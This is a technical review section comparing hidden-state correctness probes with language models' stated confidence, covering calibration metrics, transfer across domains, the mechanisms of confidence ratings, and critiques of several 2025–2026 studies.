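### What the grades contribute

A simple correctness probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the logarithmic score on the graded answers. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, adjusting *b* stops helping when

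average of (*p* − *y*) = 0.

The probe's average probability on the training answers equals the model's accuracy on them, whatever the hidden states contain. If the hidden states contained nothing useful and the model was right 37% of the time, the probe would give every answer a probability of 0.37. Like a climatology forecast, these predictions would be well calibrated but uninformative.

A model's stated confidence gets no such correction unless someone applies one, so comparing ECE favours the probe. AUROC is a fairer test of what the hidden states contain because it doesn't depend on the scale of the confidence scores.

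### The Goodfire and Eternis study

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Raphaël Sarfati, Pratyush Tiwari and colleagues made this comparison on a model that forecasts news events. They work at Goodfire, which sells tools for reading the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which built the forecaster, so both companies would benefit from favourable results. Goodfire's agent Silico ran the experiments with human feedback.

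The forecaster is Qwen3-8B, trained further with reinforcement learning. A typical question asks where a court hearing will take place, and most questions come with retrieved news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and writes a probability. The prompt describes a reward based on the Brier score, so exaggerating should not increase the model's expected reward.

The researchers trained probes on some 50,000 graded forecasts and tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 new questions:

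| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.758 |

The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above that. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

The probe's ECE is half that of the model's stated confidence, but the probe is no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated confidence, so that 0.93 becomes 0.70 and 0.75 becomes 0.44, would leave its AUROC unchanged and might close much of the gap in ECE. However, the researchers compared the probe with the uncorrected figures.

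Calibration also depended on the type of probe. One type, which learns how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident. The type the researchers chose, which uses the covariances between hidden-state values, was much better calibrated. Both were trained on the same hidden states and grades, so the difference in calibration came from the probes. The researchers tried 756 combinations of layer, probe type and reading point, and seem to have chosen the best one by its results on the same 302 questions, which would make it look slightly better than it is.

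The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on unfamiliar news sources. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 for stated confidence on Sky Sports stories, and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera stories. Its calibration error on Al Jazeera stories was still three times its error on familiar questions, so the scale it had learned from the grades transferred only partly. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.587 on Al Jazeera stories, so rescaling could have made it better calibrated, mostly by pulling every forecast towards the average, but not much more useful.

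### Where rescaling falls short, and where it wins

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general-purpose models, training the probes on about 12,000 graded forecasts:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Here the probes also rank forecasts better, and no order-preserving rescaling could close that gap. Leakage might explain part of the gap, because the probes read the reasoning text, where GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes drafts its probability. After the researchers removed such cases, the better ranking was well supported only for GLM-4.5-Air, for which 1,747 forecasts remained and the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of the 2,960 test forecasts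 remained, and the lead was 0.055, with an interval that includes zero (−0.006 to 0.111).

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, make a stronger case against rescaling. They argue that a model's stated figure reflects how willing it is to commit to an answer, so a correction fitted to one set of questions transfers poorly to another. They trained a linear probe on TriviaQA, reading the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

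| Questions | Accuracy | Stated ECE | Probe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions, where a probe that had learned only the model's average accuracy on TriviaQA would have been about 46 points too high. It must therefore have detected from the hidden states that these questions were harder for the model. It also ranked the answers better than the stated figure did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812. Its error of 0.075 on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks, because it is larger than the model's accuracy there.

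The probes predict correctness mostly by detecting which questions the model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong samples for the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for a second model, Ministral. Picking the sample with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking the most common answer.

Results are more mixed in mathematics, the only domain where Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the alternatives to the probe. They trained probes on a standard problem set and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. For ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe clearly beat rescaled token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. The same kind of rescaling might have corrected the forecaster's stated figure, but here it failed on the harder problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled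 stated figure had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had the higher AUROC (0.929, against 0.865 for the best alternative).

### Spread and stated confidence in the same forecasters

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also measures the spread. In the temperature test mentioned earlier, agreement among the 8-billion-parameter model's samples fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Accuracy stayed near 37% for most of the temperature range and ended at 33%. Average stated confidence stayed near 50% almost throughout.

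The test shows that a reader can't use the stated confidence to judge how much the answers they get will vary. It doesn't prove that stated confidence is independent of the model's own distribution, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the setting can affect the model only through the text it has already written.

The researchers also made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning, by giving it an empty reasoning block. One pass through the model yields the probabilities of these immediate answers, which matched their sampled frequencies almost exactly (*r* = 0.982). The immediate answer was the same as the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions, and on 64% and 56% in two sets from Al Jazeera. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and hardly changed the stated confidence. Forecasting from supplied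 articles differs in this respect from hard mathematics, where a model usually has to reason before it has a candidate answer.

The spread of the model's immediate answers predicted well which questions it would get right. The researchers divided the questions into thirds by entropy, calculated from the eight likeliest answers. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the lowest third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. But in the lowest third, entropy was close to zero, so nearly all the probability was on one answer, yet that answer was wrong almost half the time. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on only 4% of questions and settled on the same wrong answer on 72%. The spread is therefore useful for ranking questions, but badly overconfident when read as a probability. A classifier that used the spread to decide when to skip reasoning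 still saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time from the prompt. The stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning text changed no more than it does between repeated runs. When they inserted a fabricated article instead, the model adopted its claim and cited it openly on 81% of questions. Across both experiments, changes in a probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability and went in the same direction 84% of the time.

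The researchers call the probe a lie detector, but that is too strong, because failing to mention an article is not a lie. They contrast the 0.57 with a correlation of 0.22 between changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning text, but the 0.22 comes from the removal experiment alone, so the two are not directly comparable. The experiment does show that the probe responds to the evidence in the prompt, not just to the kind of question.

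### Predicting success before and during reasoning

Other studies test how early a correctness probe works. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided long chains of thought at each intermediate answer and trained probes to predict whether that answer was right. Across six reasoning models and four datasets, the probes' expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe was 79% accurate at the answer and 14 percentage points less accurate a tenth of the way towards it. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough reduced token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. Without this intervention, the model kept reasoning, so it was apparently not acting on the information the probe detected.

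*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Token entropy and length together reached at most 0.59, but those baselines leave out difficulty. Half of the mathematics problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it picked up more than which half a problem came from, though problems within each half still varied in difficulty.

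David also capped replies at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some answers marked wrong may be unfinished. Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much such a cap can matter. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that could be read were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would largely predict length.

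Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states before it wrote anything to predict whether a majority vote over five answers would be right. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that some of the information remained in a form the linear probe could not extract.

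Their other main result concerns whether a probe detects what is hard for people or what is hard for the model. On problems from a school competition, probes predicted how hard the problems were for human students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. The probes predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. The comparison is not quite even, because students' scores are a less noisy target than a handful of model samples. Still, the model's activations contain plenty of information about which kinds of problems are generally hard, and a probe could learn to rely on that.

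Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had a model ask a question about its own partial solution and used a probe to read its hidden states before and after. The probe's Brier score was 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one, but these scores are hard to judge without the accuracy on the same data. When the researchers intervened only if the probe score was low and an external scoring model also rated a step as weak, about half of the selected solutions were wrong, compared with about a fifth when they intervened regardless. However, answering the model's question damaged right solutions about as much as it repaired wrong ones.

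### Hidden states against readers of the text

Many studies compare their probes only with weak predictors that read the visible text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for prompt length by removing the part of each hidden-state value that length predicts, but length is only one sign of difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues add a baseline classifier that uses the words in the question. On mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their linear probe scored 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. On programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

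Kirin has the most thorough comparison of this kind, on logic puzzles with a 2.6-billion-parameter model. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each answer. On the first set of puzzles, it had the AUROC of 0.76 mentioned earlier, while DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same text, reached 0.77. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token probabilities and six simple facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, reached 0.681, about the same as the hidden states at 0.683. Combining them with the hidden states gave 0.734, but the interval for that improvement just included zero.

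Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle rules out difficulty as the explanation for the probe's scores. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of such pairs, and a simple word-based classifier did so in 75%. The reason seems to be that wrong answers tended to come sooner. The probe chose correctly in 76% of pairs where the wrong answer came first and in 52% of the others. Both the probe and the classifier were apparently detecting signs that the model was about to answer prematurely. On school mathematics, where right and wrong answers did not differ in this way, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is compatible with chance.

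Probing a model's hidden states is sometimes clearly more informative than reading its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Gnaneswar Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe of its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap. The model had evidently computed something about validity that its answers did not reveal.

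But most of that information was already in the model's output probabilities. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. The model always scored "yes" higher, but by less when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the threshold between the two answers, a one-parameter correction, raised accuracy to 81%. This is also a form of rescaling, applied to the answer instead of the confidence. Villuri and colleagues also had a 4-billion-parameter model write its own conclusions. On new kinds of problem, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probe did (0.947 versus 0.818), because the model's wrong answers were often fragments.

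### Transfer to new domains

A probe should work on subjects it was not trained on if it detects a general signal of knowing, but not if it has instead learned which topics are hard. How well probes transfer depends heavily on the model and the pair of tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes fail when the new task is very different, that probes trained on different tasks have dissimilar weights, and that combining several probes did not help. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe applied to another dataset kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Gemma and Qwen probes on average did worse than that guess.

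Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on judging how two sentences relate had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.587 on the sentence task. Transfer between factual questions and mathematics seems particularly poor. A probe in *No Answer Needed* (2025), which reads the hidden state after the question, transferred from TriviaQA to other datasets but not to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A baseline classifier did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA but transferred less well, which is evidence against both having learned the same superficial cues. Within mathematics, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between GSM8K and olympiad problems.

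These studies mostly measure ranking. Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, and the two came apart. They tested four probes for the same 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training data | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 0.69 | 0.25 |

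The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average. Xi and colleagues also found that their TriviaQA probe's ranking transferred to mathematics without its probability scale. This would be expected if probes learn the ranking from the hidden states and the scale from the grades. The good calibration across factual datasets shows that the scale can transfer to similar questions, even when accuracy changes a great deal.

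### Whose knowledge does the probe show?

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that their forecaster's overconfidence comes more from failing to report what it knows about its own reliability than from lacking that knowledge. On the opposing view, the probe is separate from the model and was trained on its record, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model knows how reliable it is. Post-processing similarly corrects a weather ensemble, and no one credits the correction to the weather model.

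Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, support the second view. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models to predict whether an answer is correct from the text alone. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.160 and 0.805 for Llama's own stated confidence. A model trained on other models' graded answers can therefore be well calibrated and distinguish correct from incorrect answers without access to the answering model's hidden states. Like probes, it needed recalibrating on new datasets, but 5% of the new data was enough.

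Xiao and colleagues also tested directly whether models have an advantage in judging themselves. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. Since neither model showed much skill at the task, their similar scores are weaker evidence against a self-judging advantage than they appear to be.

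*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sensitive test, which predicted each model's correctness from its own hidden states and from those of other models that had read the same question. On the full datasets, a model's own states gave no general advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could predict Llama's success by detecting that Gemma was likely to succeed. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On these, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better for factual questions in all three main models, but had no advantage for mathematics at any depth in the network.

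The factual advantage is small. On TriviaQA, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and the reported figures imply that the own-state probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The selection of questions also handicaps the outsider. A probe that predicts Llama's success from Gemma's hidden states learns to rely on signs that Gemma will succeed, because on most questions Llama then succeeds too. On the selected questions, those signs are misleading. Some of the gap may therefore reflect misleading information about Gemma rather than extra information about Llama. Even so, it would be information about Gemma's own success, which is the kind of private knowledge the test was meant to detect.

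The result makes sense because the two kinds of question require different things. A model's ability to recall a treaty's date depends on what it retained from its training text, which may differ from what another model retained. Its ability to solve an algebra problem depends more on the problem's difficulty, which any capable reader can assess. So a correctness probe probably picks up a little about which facts the model itself retained and a good deal about difficulty that an outsider could also judge, on a scale set by the grader.

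The part of a probe's signal that is specific to the model may also overlap with the model's spread over answers. Xi and colleagues found that their probe was no better than answer frequency at distinguishing right from wrong samples for the same question. In Kirin's experiments, once several finished answers were available, combining the early probe with their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain.

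## How a stated confidence is produced and why it departs from internal signals

Users see a probe's estimate only if a developer builds a system to display it. They normally see the confidence figure the model writes, which the model's hidden states must also determine. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced where that figure comes from, mainly in the company's Gemma 3 27B.

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result in its hidden states and retrieve it later. The experiments favour storage and retrieval.

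### From the answer to the written rating

The researchers first had Gemma answer trivia questions, and it got 77% right. For each question, they then wrote a new prompt containing the question, Gemma's answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer's chance of being correct. Gemma had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

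The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break just after the answer and the final colon, from which Gemma writes its rating. A language model computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. If it already holds a confidence signal, Gemma formed that signal before being asked for a rating. The token after the line break served as a control.

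The researchers first built a direction for steering Gemma's confidence ratings. They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflects how sure Gemma was rather than whether it was right. Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the control token or at the first token of the answer.

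Patching tests whether a single hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which removed the information identifying the answer, and Gemma's high confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original hidden state at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token's recovered none. In the reverse test, replacing only the line break's hidden state with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

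The researchers swapped hidden states between questions to rule out the possibility that the line break simply holds a copy of the answer, which Gemma evaluates later. Inserting the line-break state from a low-rated answer into a prompt with a high-rated answer lowered the rating, and the opposite swap raised it. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, and the shifts were larger than those from swaps between two answers with similar ratings.

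The last test followed the route the information takes. Attention is the mechanism by which a token's hidden state draws on earlier tokens, and researchers can block it between chosen tokens. Here they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |
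| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |

The model gathers information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it at the final colon some layers later, so it evidently does not compute the rating afresh from the question and answer at the colon.

This route carries only part of the information. In the longer prompt, stopping every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When the line break alone could still attend to it, 40% still changed. Kumaran and colleagues call storage and retrieval the dominant mechanism, but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but disrupting the line break had no effect, apparently because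 the end of the reasoning text held the same information.

The researchers conclude that confidence forms automatically as a model answers. However, their prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before, which hints that a check is coming. The experiments show that Gemma evaluates an answer early when prompted this way, but it might not do so in ordinary conversation.

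### A judgement of one finished answer

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence rating reflects more than its token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's, together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%. With a different regression setting, that hidden state alone explained about 75%.

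Although they describe the rating as a richer evaluation of the answer, it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the answer's average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Much of the extra variation in the ratings may therefore have nothing to do with correctness.

The test most relevant to a model's spread targets the token just before the answer. The hidden state there produces the probabilities of the answer's possible first words, so it is a natural place for information about the alternatives. Steering, patching and disrupting this state had no effect on the rating, and the state explained only about 20% of the variation in ratings. The test covers only one token, and Gemma could recover similar information from the question elsewhere. The researchers also did not sample repeated answers, so they never compared the rating with the spread itself. Still,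 the results suggest that the rating is a judgement the model makes after reading its finished answer.

In the treaty example, each rating would reflect how well one year seems to fit the question, so the ratings for the three years could add up to more than 100%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added up the confidences that language models stated for competing answers on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. Averaged over six open-weight models, the four confidences totaled between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

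The totals were lower, between 135% and 243%, when the same answer appeared in the user's message instead of the model's own turn. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average for answers in the model's turn, and ratings on a verbal scale were 27 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 11 and 22 points. Some extra confidence in its own answers would normally be reasonable, because an answer a model chose is more likely to be right than a random option. Here the extra confidence was misplaced, because the researchers had inserted all four options, three of them wrong. Moving the answer to the user's message cut the ECE of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average.

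### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a model's stated confidence with how often it succeeded. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem, another asked only for its chance of solving it, and a joint prompt asked for both.

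Each model answered every question 50 times, and a linear probe was trained to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with binned accuracy. On new questions, such probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. Probes for stated confidence, trained on a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

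Each linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and stated-confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a confidence.

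They then calculated the confidence direction differently, by subtracting the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and fell to −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on the problem distorts the model's confidence.

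The name doesn't fit the experiment well. Under the joint prompt, the model states its confidence first and then solves the problem, and Miao and Ungar took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Reasoning text therefore cannot be the cause, though being told that a solution must follow may change how the model rates itself. The reversal might also have a simpler source. If the model gave higher ratings to problems it tended to get wrong under the joint prompt, that alone would make the two directions point opposite ways.

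### Does orthogonal mean unrelated?

Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still give strongly correlated outputs. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. One probe reads only the first, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, with weights (0, 1), so the cosine between their weights is zero. But if the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, so do the probes' outputs.

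In general, for probes with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the covariance of the outputs is

*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The cosine depends on *w*₁ᵀ*w*₂ and leaves Σ out. Hidden states have strongly correlated components, so the two quantities can be very different.

Chance would also produce a cosine near zero. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in size, which is about 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states of 3,584 numbers. Values below 0.04 are therefore a weak finding by themselves. The rise to +0.26 under the second method shows how much the result depends on how researchers construct the directions.

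Miao and Ungar recognize part of this problem and report further tests in an appendix. They extracted ten directions for each quantity instead of one, continuing until the remaining hidden states no longer predicted it. In the two-number example, this procedure would find both numbers for both probes, so the overlap would be visible. In Qwen, the two sets of directions were about as far apart as random ones. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the probe's ability to predict stated confidence.

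The most useful figure is the canonical correlation, the highest correlation between any weighted combination of one set and any weighted combination of the other. It was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and reached 0.40 in one. The signals for accuracy and stated confidence in this model are therefore weakly related rather than independent. The near-zero cosine could not have been evidence of even this weak relation.

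### Steering the stated figure towards the probe's

The stated-confidence direction affects what the model writes. Miao and Ungar built it using 11 versions of the rating prompt, some telling the model to be very doubtful and others encouraging it. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model gave low ratings from the average when it gave high ones. On mathematics problems, steering along this direction moved Mistral's average rating from 23% to 99%. A direction calculated only from mathematics also worked on factual questions, although Qwen's ratings there moved by no more than about 12 points across the whole range.

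Miao and Ungar used this direction to correct the ratings question by question:

1. The accuracy probe reads the hidden state and estimates the model's chance of success. A correction fitted to other graded questions adjusts the estimate.
2. On a set of practice questions, the researchers measure what average rating each steering strength produces.
3. For a new question, they look up the strength that should produce the probe's estimate and apply it while the model writes its rating.

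They took the average of 50 steered ratings for each question and compared it with the model's accuracy over 50 attempts:

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar call this a four- to sevenfold improvement, though the ratios in their results range more widely. A user would normally see one rating, which would be noisier than an average of 50 ratings.

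The improvement comes from the probe, a separate classifier trained on graded answers. Steering makes the model write the estimate that the probe has already computed. A developer could get at least as good a number by displaying that estimate directly, but the experiment doesn't include this comparison. The result shows that researchers can precisely control the confidence a model states, but not that they have repaired a connection inside the model between what it computes about its accuracy and what it writes.

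### How large the gap is

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (August 2026) reports the broadest measurement, covering 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, it compares each model's stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The correlation across questions within a task averaged 0.135.

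The correlation was stronger between averages, at 0.48 with one point for each combination of model, task and prompt. Most of this came from instruction-tuned models scoring higher than base models on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was zero.

Part of the weakness comes from how the scores are distributed. If a model gives nearly every answer 9 or 10 out of 10, the score cannot show which answers are more certain, even if the model's internal signals differ. The researchers therefore call stated confidence a lossy channel. More varied scores help to rank answers, and models that gave them tended to have higher correlations, but their scores were also further from the token probabilities on average.

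Token probability is one internal signal, but the spread over possible answers matters more for this report's question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, and with a probe trained to predict whether those answers would disagree. The study used preregistered hypotheses and tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals.

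They also applied Murphy's decomposition to 842 questions for which they had all three signals:

| Signal | Reliability penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe for disagreement | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models were right on 28% of these questions, so always giving the base rate would score 0.202. The raw stated ratings were far too high, but the researchers rescaled them before this comparison, which is why the reliability penalty is so small. Resolution is the fairer comparison, and here the spread carried twice as much information about correctness as the stated confidence. ECE alone would have favoured stated confidence, because the rescaled ratings stayed close to the base rate.

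*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applied the same decomposition to 12 models on 38 tasks. The models included larger commercial ones such as GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all since superseded by newer versions. Stated confidence had reasonable resolution, but its calibration error was much higher than that of a rating of effort. These results are averages over all 12 models, many of them small, so they may not hold for the strongest ones. Ghosh and colleagues found poor resolution in the small Qwen models, which is the main difference between the two results.

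In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. A linear probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. Yet the models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, with about the same error rate at each.

The probe detected from the hidden states that something earlier was wrong, but it performed near chance when the researchers used it to predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. This result does not support the title's suggestion that the models knew their answers were wrong and did not say so. Reporting what the probe found would not have been enough to make a stated confidence in the final answer accurate.

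### Sensitivity to the prompt

If stated confidence measured a stable internal quantity, asking for it in different ways would give similar results. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise rank correlations were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, all below the 0.60 they had set as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

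The choice to answer or pass had explicit stakes. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2 and passing scored 0. With a chance *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2,

so passing is better only if *p* is below two-thirds. The models gave a confidence of at least 90 in 87% of cases, and in 27% of those they nevertheless chose to pass. Either the number or the choice did not reflect the model's chance of being right.

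The low correlations may exaggerate the instability. Rank correlations are unreliable when most scores are almost the same, because small differences then determine their order. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore measured absolute agreement instead, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between a numerical and a verbal scale was 0.95 for GPT 5.2 mini and 0.94 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.88 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.78 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Larger commercial models therefore seem much less sensitive to the rating scale than the small Qwen models were, although agreement between scales does not mean that either is calibrated.

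Stated confidence also depends on the rest of the prompt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tested the effect of putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three, even criticism, raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. When the prompt included sample ratings that all had the same score, the model's own scores varied less.

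The mechanism in Gemma suggests where these effects could arise. Instructions that come after the answer cannot change the evaluation the model has already stored at the line break, so a change of rating scale must act later, when the model puts that evaluation into words. Text before the question could change the evaluation itself. Kumaran and colleagues did not test changes in wording or tone, but their methods could be used to find where such changes take effect.

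### Explaining the gap

Miao and Ungar attribute the gap to the model failing to use information it already has when it states its confidence. In support, they found that directions taken from base models could still change the confidence ratings of instruction-tuned models. This shows that the same directions affect stated confidence after further training. It is weaker evidence that the tuned models keep an accurate estimate and don't use it, because the directions were for stated confidence, not accuracy.

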